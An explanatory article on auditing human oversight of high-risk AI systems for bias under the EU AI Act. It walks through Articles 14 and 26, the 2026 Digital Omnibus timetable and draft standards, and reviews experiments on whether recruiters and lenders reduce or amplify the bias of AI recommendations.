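# Auditing human oversight and feedback for bias under the EU AI Act

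## What the AI Act requires, of whom, and from when

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It classifies AI systems by risk and sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. One of these duties is human oversight, which means that people must be able to monitor such a system, interpret its output and overrule it. Auditing that oversight for bias means checking whether the overseers make decisions more or less fair, and whether retraining the system on their decisions introduces bias into it.

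Suppose an employer uses a tool that screens job applications and recommends an interview or a rejection for each. It recommends rejecting one applicant. A recruiter opens the file, sees the recommendation, and either confirms it or invites the applicant anyway. Some months later, the tool's developer retrains it on the recruiters' decisions.

Bias can enter when the tool makes a recommendation, when a recruiter reviews it and when the tool is retrained. The recommendation may be biased because the tool learned from years of hiring in which women did worse than equally qualified men. The recruiter may then accept it without scrutiny because of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But the recruiter can also introduce a bias that the tool never had by overriding it, which means deciding against its recommendation. An override is favourable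 if it helps the applicant and adverse if it harms them. A recruiter who makes favourable overrides more readily for borderline applicants from one group than for equally borderline applicants from another is overriding selectively, even if each override looks defensible on its own. Retraining on these decisions creates a feedback loop, in which one office's habit becomes a pattern in the next version's recommendations, recruiters confirm many of them, and the version after that learns from those confirmations.

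### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Article 6(2) covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and several kinds of biometric system as examples. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as surgical robots. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from high-risk status, for instance those that do only preparatory work and pose no significant risk, but never a system that profiles people. A tool that ranks applicants on their personal traits will therefore rarely be exempt, even if a recruiter reviews its rankings.

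The duties fall mainly on the provider and the deployer. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its authority. In the hiring case, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. A bank that builds its own credit model is both. The recruiter is neither and has no duties of their own under these articles. A reviewer is a person who, like the recruiter, is assigned by the deployer to oversee outputs and can accept or change them.

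The draft European standard on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, repeats the Act's definitions and notes that a deployer can count as a provider in certain circumstances. Under Article 25, one such circumstance is a substantial modification of the system. An employer that retrains a bought-in tool on its own recruiters' decisions should find out early whether it has taken on the provider's duties.

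### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, shows no change to this article.

Paragraph 1 obliges the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "effectively", such as a share of errors that reviewers must catch or a minimum time per case. A screen with a score and two buttons gives the recruiter a review step, but it takes evidence to establish whether the oversight is effective.

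Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies in particular to risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight therefore supplements those requirements, and a provider cannot release a tool it knows to be biased and rely on recruiters to correct it.

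Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider may build measures into the system before release, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For a hiring tool, a built-in measure might be a screen that records the recruiter's own assessment before showing the recommendation, and a measure for the deployer might be a second review of a sample of rejections. The provider must identify the measures in both cases, so an instruction manual that leaves oversight entirely to the deployer does not meet the requirement.

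Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system, as delivered, must enable reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | What the reviewer must be able to do | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to spot anomalies and unexpected performance | The recruiter knows that the tool handles career breaks badly, and notices when rejections of returning parents jump |
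| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much | The recruiter knows that a "reject" label pulls their own judgement towards it |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly, with the tools and methods available | The recruiter knows whether a score of 40 is a rank among applicants or an estimate of job performance |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can invite an applicant whom the tool would reject |
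| 14(4)(e) | Intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure | The recruiter can stop automatic rejection letters from going out |

The provider's duty is to make these abilities possible. Point (b) requires only that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias, not that they resist it or that anyone measure whether they do. The words "in any particular situation" make point (d) stronger than it looks. An employer that limited how many times a month recruiters could override the tool would have trouble reconciling that limit with this wording.

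Article 14 does not specify at what point in the process a person must review the system's output. With a human in the loop, a person decides on each output before it takes effect, as the recruiter does here. A human on the loop monitors the system as it acts and can intervene or reverse the result. Point (b) specifically mentions systems that supply recommendations for human decisions, so it applies most directly to the first arrangement. The stop function in point (e) matters most where the system acts by itself.

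Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum uses where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 14 does not require a second reviewer for any other use, so it is lawful for a single recruiter to review each candidate's file.

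### What the deployer owes

A well-designed review screen does little if the person in front of it is untrained or afraid to disagree. That part belongs to the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, paragraph 2, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". (That copy predates the July amendment, so anyone who relies on the exact wording should compare it with the current consolidated text.)

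An auditor can check each of the four requirements. Competence and training concern what the recruiter knows about the job, the tool and its weak points. Authority concerns whether the recruiter's override stands, without a manager quietly undoing it. Support includes time and someone to ask. The Act defines none of the four and sets no minimum hours or qualifications.

Article 26(1) closes the gap in Article 14(3) by requiring deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, so an employer must carry out any oversight measure the instructions contain. Article 26(3) lets the employer decide how to organise its own staff and resources to do this, and leaves all its other duties under EU or national law in place.

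Four further provisions support this arrangement:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events in a log over its lifetime.
- Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that go on learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs shape later inputs.
- Article 26(5) obliges the deployer to monitor the system in operation, and to suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities on finding reason to think it may present a risk.
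- Article 26(6) obliges the deployer to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

### Automation bias and the reviewer's own prejudice

Article 14 mentions automation bias but not the recruiter's own prejudice, although the two call for opposite remedies. A recruiter who follows the tool too readily needs encouragement to disagree with it, whereas one who overrides it mainly when the applicant has a foreign surname needs those overrides checked. An organisation that read only Article 14(4) could train its staff against over-reliance and so increase the number of prejudiced overrides.

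The wider aim in Article 14(2) fills the gap, at least on its most natural reading. It covers risks to fundamental rights that arise when a system is used for its intended purpose. Non-discrimination is a fundamental right under Article 21 of the EU's Charter, and a recruiter who overrides a hiring tool is using it for its intended purpose, so discrimination through overrides is one of these risks. Recital 9 of the amending regulation gives this reading some support, because in it the European Union recognises that harmful biases "could also result from the actions of the deployers".

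That recital offers only limited support, though, because it explains a different provision, Article 4a, which allows providers and deployers, under strict conditions, to process special category data (ethnic origin, health, religion and the like) to detect bias. Article 4a expressly does not oblige deployers to look for bias. A provider could also argue that a recruiter's prejudice predates the tool and is the employer's responsibility. Article 14(4) does not settle that argument, and the Court of Justice has had no occasion to, because the duties do not yet apply.

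An auditor who finds selective overrides therefore has a stronger case if the finding does not rely on Article 14 alone. Article 26(2) helps, because a reviewer who discriminates is hard to describe as competent. Discrimination law helps more, because it already binds the employer, whether the unequal treatment came from the tool or the recruiter.

### When the duties apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its original text set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of the high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus moved that date. Parliament and Council adopted the amendment on 8 July 2026, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July. Sources that still give 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, including press reports from that August, follow the superseded text. The Act's general date of application is still 2 August 2026, however,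 and many of its other rules did start then.

| System | Articles 12, 14, 15 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses (hiring, credit, education, biometrics and others) | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market or in service before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly from that date on |
| Earlier systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

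The first two rows come from the amended Article 113 and the others from the amended Article 111(2), which excludes certain large EU information systems covered by a separate rule. The duties for AI in regulated products may still change. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people equally well, and it may limit the Act's duties there, including human oversight. Machinery no longer falls under the main regime and will get equivalent requirements through its own regulation.

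Under Recital 39 of the amendment, the exemption for earlier systems depends on when the first unit of a given type and model was sold. If a provider lawfully sold one copy of a screening tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that tool with no additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. An employer could buy such a tool in 2029 and have no obligations under Article 26, while a competitor using a newer product would have to comply in full. A public employment service using the exempt tool has until August 2030 to comply.

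Retraining makes this exemption uncertain. Suppose a tool went into service in 2026 and its developer retrains it every spring on recruiters' decisions. Neither Article 111(2) nor recital 39 settles whether the spring 2028 retraining counts as a significant change in design. Recital 177 of the original Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. This definition is hard to apply to a tool from 2026, which may never have had a conformity assessment, the provider's formal check that a system meets the requirements. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm summary, uses the phrase "substantially modified" without addressing this difficulty. The cautious course is to treat any retraining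 that visibly shifts the recommendations as possibly ending the exemption.

The duties were delayed because technical standards and the appointment of national authorities were late, according to recitals 2 and 40 of the amendment. The Commission had first proposed to link the start of the duties to its own decision that the standards were available. According to the law firm note Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and Parliament both rejected that mechanism in favour of fixed dates. The dates therefore hold even if the standards are late again.

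### Standards and guidance so far

Once the Official Journal cites a European standard as harmonised, anyone who follows it has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider without one has to show conformity from the text of the Act alone.

Work on standards for high-risk systems has run well behind schedule. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023. The two bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August 2025, according to a timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) that was last updated in October 2026. In response, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional fast track, under which a draft that does well at the public enquiry stage can skip the final formal vote. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the standard's next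 version.

By October 2026, only one standard, EN 18286, had gained harmonised status. It did so on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard, which CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July, sets out a quality management system for providers. It is not a standard on human oversight.

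Oversight has moved between drafts, so older references to it can mislead. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 once covered logging, transparency and human oversight, as the Serbian standards institute (ISS) entry *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025) still shows. The current version covers only logging. It went out for enquiry on 28 May 2026, and CEN lists 30 May 2027 as its publication date, about six months before the hiring and credit duties begin.

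Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. DIN's contents list includes headings on awareness of automation bias and testing for it, on overload of the people in charge, and on the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. A requirement to test for automation bias would go further than Article 14(4)(b), which covers only awareness. No heading covers the reviewer's own prejudice, so the draft seems likely to omit it, as the Act does. Both parts are meant mainly for providers and contain less on how an employer should run a review team.

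The companion standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is international and further along. It describes general logging capabilities and an information model, and prEN 18229-1 refers to it while adding what the Act specifically requires. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage. As of October, it was not among the harmonised standards.

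How these texts are developed is in dispute. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed an inquiry that closed on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration. The European Commission (2026) had replied to the inquiry.

The European Commission's own guidelines are not final either. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026, with a consultation until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that adoption was due by the end of the year. The guidelines will help an employer decide whether its tool is high-risk, but they will not explain how to oversee it. They are also not binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The amended Article 96 requires separate guidance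 on the duties in Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26, which include the provider's and the deployer's duties on human oversight, but it sets no date.

In the meantime, the most practical official material comes from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, which has published guides to the high-risk requirements, including human oversight. The guides are not binding, even in Spain. An auditor can cite them as one supervisor's view of good practice, but a deployer does not break the Act by departing from them if it achieves effective oversight by other means.

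## Whether human reviewers remove bias or add it

Whether a deployer's oversight is effective is partly an empirical question, because it depends on what happens to decisions once people review them. *TechDispatch 2/2025*, a guidance paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines effective oversight as involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes" and counts fairness among those outcomes. The definition has no legal force under the AI Act, but by its standard a review step that does not tangibly improve outcomes is not effective oversight.

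Applying that test to a hiring tool means comparing outcomes for two groups, for example women and men, in three cases: the tool's recommendations, recruiters' decisions without the tool, and recruiters' decisions with it. The simplest measure for each case is the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the other's. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Without the first two ratios, an auditor can't tell whether reviewers reduced the tool's bias or added their own.

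### Two failures with opposite remedies

Automation bias leads reviewers to accept biased recommendations, and selective override introduces bias even when the recommendations are fair. Psychologists also describe algorithm aversion, a general reluctance to take a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. This aversion is not in itself prejudice, because a recruiter who distrusts every score equally makes more erratic decisions without favouring anyone.

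Training reviewers to question a tool can increase the effect of their own bias, as a hypothetical example shows. A fair tool screens 100 men and 100 women and recommends 40 of each for interview. Recruiters override it to interview 6 of the 60 rejected men but only 3 of the 60 rejected women, though both groups are equally borderline. As a result, 46 men and 43 women get interviews, a women-to-men ratio of 0.93. The employer then trains the recruiters to question the tool, and they override it twice as often, with the same preference for men. Interviews now go to 52 men and 46 women, and the ratio falls to 0.88.

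Now suppose the tool is biased and recommends 40 men but only 30 women. The employer, worried about prejudiced overrides, requires a manager to approve each one, and recruiters mostly stop overriding the tool. The ratio stays near the tool's 0.75 because the rule also deters recruiters who would have advanced good candidates the tool passed over. An employer can't know which remedy to choose until it finds out which failure is more common.

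Research on automation bias and research on algorithm aversion developed separately and produced contradictory results. Work on selective adherence later connected them by asking whether people follow advice when it agrees with what they already believe. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and cites a 2023 study of public-sector decisions by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc when discussing the idea that people give more weight to outputs that confirm their biases and discount those that do not. Similarly, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that police officers followed AI advice when it matched their professional intuition. If so, the same reviewer can show automation bias in one case and algorithm aversion in another, depending on whether the advice fits what they already believe.

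Other early studies examined how willing people are to resist a biased system. Jussupow and colleagues reported in 2021 that only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a gender-biased AI. Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh (2024) suggested that oversight may not reduce bias because people do not necessarily feel guilty when they follow a biased algorithm, as responsibility seems to pass to whoever issued the instruction. These studies established that selective adherence happens, but not how much discrimination remains after review in ordinary hiring or lending.

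### When reviewers know which AI is biased

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, tested both failures in one experiment with 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul and colleagues report the experiment, and its design affects how widely the results apply.

The team first created applicants whose true performance it knew. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in the two countries did two tasks. In one, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as they could, which represented job performance. In the other, they decided how much they would repay if a lender gave them 100 points that then grew to 300, which represented reliability as a borrower.

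The researchers then trained four prediction models on these data, two for hiring and two for lending. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They gave men much higher scores than women, and Germans somewhat higher scores than Italians. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which does not guarantee equal selection rates. The researchers had first tried adjusting the weight of each training example, but could not protect both characteristics at once. Leaving out gender and nationality lowered the lending model's accuracy from 0.917 to 0.845, with a similar drop in hiring.

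Between June and August 2023, the 1,411 professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one applicant from each pair to hire or lend to. The researchers gave 474 of them the fair AI, 477 the generic one and 460 no AI. Beforehand, everyone stated how much each of the six characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they favoured. Those with an AI saw its grade for each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant. The researchers also told them which AI they had, warning those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate and telling those with the fair one that relying on it would not.

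Participants followed the two AIs equally often, but not much. Even when the overall grades differed by two steps, the widest gap in the analysis, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. This cost them money. Lenders with the generic AI picked applicants who repaid about 110 points on average, but would have received 120 by following its recommendations. Participants without an AI did no better than random choice.

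*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the peer-reviewed account by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that participants slightly preferred women when they decided without AI. In a pair of one woman and one man, being the woman raised an applicant's chances by about four percentage points, with other characteristics held equal. The fair AI removed this gender gap, while the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women and also produced discrimination against Italians. German participants continued to disfavour Italians with the fair AI, even though it ignored nationality.

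Advice with so little influence could reverse the direction of a bias because it consistently shifted choices the same way, and the gap it had to overcome was only a few points wide. Random disagreement cancels out over thousands of choices, but a small, consistent shift does not.

The longer JRC report found that the reversal against women appeared among male participants, and that the generic AI had a weaker effect on female participants. The effect on nationality was largest among Italian participants, who showed no bias against Italian applicants when working alone but chose them less often with the generic AI. An employer that staffs its review team with members of the group at risk may therefore not protect that group.

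Participants' own preferences also affected their choices. The more strongly someone had said they favoured women, or Italians, the more often they chose them. The economist T. A. Khan argues that even an unbiased AI can amplify such prejudice. Suppose a woman would do work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and an employer prefers men unless the woman is better by at least 2. An employer relying on rough impressions may overestimate the difference and hire her. With an accurate AI, the employer no longer makes that error and always hires the man. Gaudeul and colleagues looked for this effect and found no clear sign of it. The link between stated preferences and choices was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI.

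The researchers conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and that they overrode the fair AI to favour the people they preferred. This slightly oversimplifies the results. Participants agreed with the AI 55% of the time and chose no better than chance, so most departures from its advice were probably random, with a small, consistent share due to prejudice. The generic AI also shifted outcomes in its own direction, so both failures were present, though each was modest.

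Two findings cast doubt on assessing oversight by asking the overseers. Participants with the generic AI rated its fairness as highly as the others rated that of the fair AI, even though the researchers had told them about its bias. People who said they had relied on the AI were also no more likely than others to have followed it, so self-reports are poor evidence of reliance.

In the banking half of the experiment, unaided lenders did not discriminate detectably by gender, nationality or age, but they gave more weight to income than the HR professionals, who largely ignored it. Lenders also reported relying less on the AI and rated it less fair and less accurate. Income is an obvious criterion for a loan, and the fair lending model gave it high importance too. But incomes often differ between groups, so lending rates may still be unequal even when a review finds no direct preference for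 men or women.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals generally put their employer's interests first. They said they would follow a company instruction even if they could see that a recommendation favoured certain people. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override recommendations. This is a small group of volunteers, but their answers suggest that a reviewer's good intentions have little effect when they conflict with the employer's norms.

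The experiment has limits. HR participants earned about €6.00 on average and lenders about €4.40, which gave them little reason to think hard. Hiring a stranger to add up numbers, based on six characteristics in a grid, is very different from reading a job application. The grid also showed gender and nationality openly and, in the generic version, attached a grade to them. Participants were warned that the AI might lead them to discriminate, which employers seldom tell their staff. One would expect this to make people resist the generic AI. It did not, which is a bad sign for reviewers who get no warning, although with so little at stake, some participants may not have taken the warning in.

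The JRC's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), states that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports this as a possibility, but does not show how large the effect would be in a real HR department.

### When recruiters cannot see names or photos

Results from a working recruitment business look better for the human reviewers. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. For each vacancy, these recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people on average, rather than sorting applications.

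Since 2023, an AI system has first shown recruiters a list of 100 recommended candidates. Recruiters can check this list and then search for more people by hand, or skip it and only search by hand. They checked the list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for 21,695.

The measure is women's selection rate divided by men's. If recruiters contact 4% of the women whose CVs are online in a given month and 5% of the men, the ratio is 0.8. Kaya and Bogers's main figures do not adjust for qualifications, although their name for the measure, conditional demographic parity, suggests that they do. The figures compare the people contacted with everyone whose CV was online. A ratio below 1 therefore does not prove that recruiters passed over equally qualified women. It could also arise if many of the vacancies were in trades where few women work.

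| Set of candidates | Jobs included | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's top candidates, as if contacted automatically | All 58,765 | 0.699 |
| The same, only where recruiters checked the list | 37,070 | 0.710 |
| People whom recruiters contacted from the AI's list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 37,070 | 0.854 |
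| Of these, people found in the later manual search | 37,070 | 0.876 |

The most trustworthy comparison is within the same jobs. Where recruiters checked the list, automatically contacting the AI's top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.710. The candidates recruiters actually picked from that list had a ratio of 0.791. For these vacancies, human selection brought women's chances closer to men's but left a gap.

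Kaya and Bogers go further and argue that humans and AI together are "more than the sum of" their parts, because the combined ratio of 0.854 exceeds the 0.813 of recruiters working alone. The evidence for this claim is weaker because the study did not randomly assign jobs to the two ways of working. Recruiters decided for each job whether to check the list, often based on how difficult the job looked and its industry. If they tended to skip the list for vacancies with fewer suitable women, the combined approach would look fairer even if the list had no effect on them.

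The AI's own lists provide a rough check, because the same model produced them for every job and Jobindex never retrained it during the study. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 in the checked jobs and 0.699 overall, which implies about 0.68 in the skipped jobs when weighted by the number of jobs. For the full list of 100, the published means (0.659 in checked jobs, 0.642 overall) imply about 0.61 in skipped jobs. So the AI's recommendations differed between the two sets of jobs by 0.03 to 0.05 without any recruiter involvement. These estimates are approximate because ratios do not average exactly, but the mix of jobs could account for most or all of the combined approach's 0.041 advantage.

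The paper's text also mistakenly gives the difference between the combined approach and recruiters alone as 0.063, but the published means differ by 0.041. The larger figure is the gap between 0.876 and 0.813, which concerns only the candidates found in the later manual search. This also makes the significance test reported for the 0.063 difference hard to interpret.

Recruiters on Jobindex could see less about candidates than participants in the JRC experiment could. The search results hide each candidate's name, photo, date of birth and gender. In September 2021, Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender and removed names and photos from the results. Kaya and Bogers therefore had to infer many candidates' gender from first names, though the trends held when they used only self-reported gender.

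This makes the recruiters' improvement on the AI puzzling. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may be aiming, perhaps without realising it, for a more diverse shortlist. That is hard to do without seeing who is a woman, although a work history contains clues. A simpler explanation is that the AI preserved an old pattern of bias that recruiters no longer reproduce because they can't see names and photos. The AI learned from candidates' responses to earlier approaches by recruiters, and Kaya and Bogers think it may have absorbed biases from the years when that information was visible. If so, hiding the information contributed at least as much to the improvement as human judgement did.

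Averages over all vacancies also hide large differences between job categories. Women's rate was 0.59 times men's among electricians, 1.39 times among executives and board members, and 0.73 times in childcare, even though nearly 64% of the CVs there are women's. Women did better than men in only 13 of the 87 categories. Since these figures compare people in the same line of work, the mix of vacancies cannot explain the whole gender gap. Individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio between jobs.

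Another reason for caution is that Kaya works for Jobindex and he alone had access to the data. The study also measures only an early outcome, because Jobindex does not know whom the companies eventually hired.

### When biased advice breaks a tie

The strongest evidence that reviewers follow AI uncritically comes from *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference on AI ethics. The researchers analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 people in the United States, recruited through an online research platform. Few were specialists, and the largest group reported only a little experience of hiring or managing staff.

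Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people for interview. Four of the CVs came from equally qualified men, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. The fifth belonged to an unqualified man and served as an attention check. Race was signalled by names and by membership of groups such as an Asian student union. A participant who chose only qualified candidates had to pick either two White candidates and one of the others, or one White candidate and both of the others.

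Participants did this four times, for jobs of either high or low status. They had no AI advice in the first round. In the other three, which came in random order, they received simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. To set the moderate level, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models favoured White candidates when ranking CVs, then applied a bias of the same strength for or against White candidates. At the severe level, the AI recommended every qualified candidate from one group and nobody from the other.

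| AI advice | Majority-White choice, high-status jobs | Majority-White choice, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias for other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias for other candidates | 9% | 14% |

The percentages are predicted probabilities from the team's statistical model. Nearly all of the bias in this study came from the AI, and the reviewers passed most of it on. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants showed no significant preference for either group. With moderately biased advice, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's rates. They measurably resisted only severe bias, by about 9 to 15 percentage points.

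The widely quoted figure of 90%, however, is the chance that a participant's three picks leaned towards the group the AI favoured, not the share of recommendations that people accepted. The design also made it unusually easy to go along with the AI. When four candidates are equally good, only the AI's advice separates them, and a participant loses nothing by taking it. A recruiter who sees that the tool has rejected the better candidate has a reason to object, which these participants lacked. The result is therefore most relevant to borderline cases, which are common in real hiring.

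Some participants took an implicit association test before the screening task and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, here race and social status, and many employers use it in training on unconscious bias. Participants who took the test first made choices that were about 13% less stereotypical. For example, they chose Black and Hispanic candidates more often for high-status jobs.

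This is weak evidence at best. Task order had a significant overall effect in combination with job status, but no direct comparison between groups was significant on its own. The effect was also on stereotyped choices in general, not on resistance to the AI in particular. People's test scores did not predict their decisions, so if the test helped, it probably served as a reminder rather than a way to find prejudiced reviewers. Whether employers should base training on this is better judged alongside the wider evidence on preparing reviewers.

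A low opinion of the AI gave people limited protection against its bias. Participants who called its recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the advice was severely biased against those candidates. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), co-author Aylin Caliskan said she did not want to hold the people using AI solely responsible, because those who build the systems know the risks. The results support her view, since participants who began with no measurable preference could have made even-handed choices if the advice had been even-handed.

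### What could explain the conflicting results

The three studies used different people, tasks and measures, so comparing them cannot isolate a cause. None of them covers welfare or medicine. Still, some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

The most promising explanation for the studies' different results is what reviewers could see about the applicant. Reviewers at the JRC saw gender and nationality in the grid, and Wilson and colleagues indicated race on every CV. At Jobindex, recruiters saw neither name nor photo, and this was the only setting where they moved outcomes closer to equality. Hiding a characteristic makes it harder to discriminate directly, but also harder to notice a pattern in the tool's advice. The protection is also partial, because the student unions on the CVs in the American experiment would have revealed a candidate's background even without the name,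 and career breaks or past employers can do the same. A direct test would give the same recruiters the same files with and without the identifying details, which none of the three studies did.

Time per case may affect whether reviewers remove bias or add it, but this is untested. Wilson and colleagues allowed four minutes for five CVs to imitate the pressure under which people fall back on quick impressions. The JRC excluded HR participants who took more than 30 minutes over the whole session, including questionnaires, so each pair of applicants got less than two and a half minutes. At Jobindex, the ratio for recruiters who checked the list rose from 0.734 among the candidates they viewed to 0.783 among those they clicked on and 0.854 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers read this as a sign that more scrutiny leads to fairer choices, and they suspect that heavy workloads explain some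 of the monthly variation. But they did not measure the time spent on each candidate, and the later stages may differ for other reasons, such as which details become visible when a recruiter opens a CV.

People also seem to discount an AI's bias when they recognise it, but miss bias they do not expect. Among participants who told Wilson and colleagues that the AI's advice was unimportant, severe bias along familiar stereotypes changed choices by an average of only 4 percentage points, while severe bias against those stereotypes changed them by 49. An earlier experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), with German and Turkish applicants, likewise found that people relied less on an AI once they noticed its bias.

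The visibility of a tool's bias cannot fully explain how reviewers respond to it, though. The JRC told its participants that the generic AI took gender and nationality into account, and they still followed it as often as the fair one. Perhaps seeing a tool make biased recommendations affects reviewers more than reading a notice about the bias. Visibility cannot explain the Jobindex result at all, because recruiters who could not see gender could hardly have noticed a gender bias in the list.

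The reviewers' own preferences account for much of the rest. In the JRC study, participants acted on their stated preferences whatever the AI recommended. The American participants showed no significant preference until the AI's recommendations influenced them. At Jobindex, differences between recruiters hardly mattered, as one would expect when recruiters can't see the characteristic they might have a preference about. Similarly, in an older study by Peng and colleagues (2019), which Kaya and Bogers discuss, giving people gender-balanced lists of candidates reduced bias in some professions but not in those where people had strong preferences.

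The same tool can therefore need different safeguards in different offices. If reviewers treat groups about equally when working without the tool, the main danger is the tool's own bias, and correcting it helps most. If reviewers already favor some groups, their overrides will lead to unfair decisions even when the tool is fair, unless someone checks them. An employer can find out which case applies by having reviewers judge a sample of files before they see any recommendation.

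## Deciding where a person reviews, with what time and authority

An employer using a hiring tool can have a recruiter review every application before a decision takes effect (human in the loop). The employer can also send recruiters only selected applications and let the tool decide the rest, or let the tool decide everything while someone monitors it with the power to reverse its decisions (human on the loop). Article 14 of the AI Act allows any of these arrangements if the oversight matches the system's risks, autonomy and context.

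Spain's supervisory agency has a clearer preference. In its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025) usually recommends a human in the loop rather than on the loop for high-risk uses, even at high volume, because harm to someone's rights can be hard to reverse. In one of its examples, a system proposes how much aid a family should get, and a public official examines each application before setting the amount. The deployer chooses the type of oversight and should document that choice, while the provider has to build the controls it requires.

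This reasoning applies to hiring. If a recruiter discovers a wrong rejection three weeks later, it may be too late to reverse it because someone else has the job. Monitoring also gives a recruiter little reason to open any particular file, so it may reveal a jump in rejections but rarely an individual mistake.

The main objection is volume, and AESIA concedes that people often cannot check every action of a busy system. Reviewers with too long a queue keep up by approving. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, an opinion piece by McClune (2026), recounts a 404 Media report that several contractors hired to grade AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

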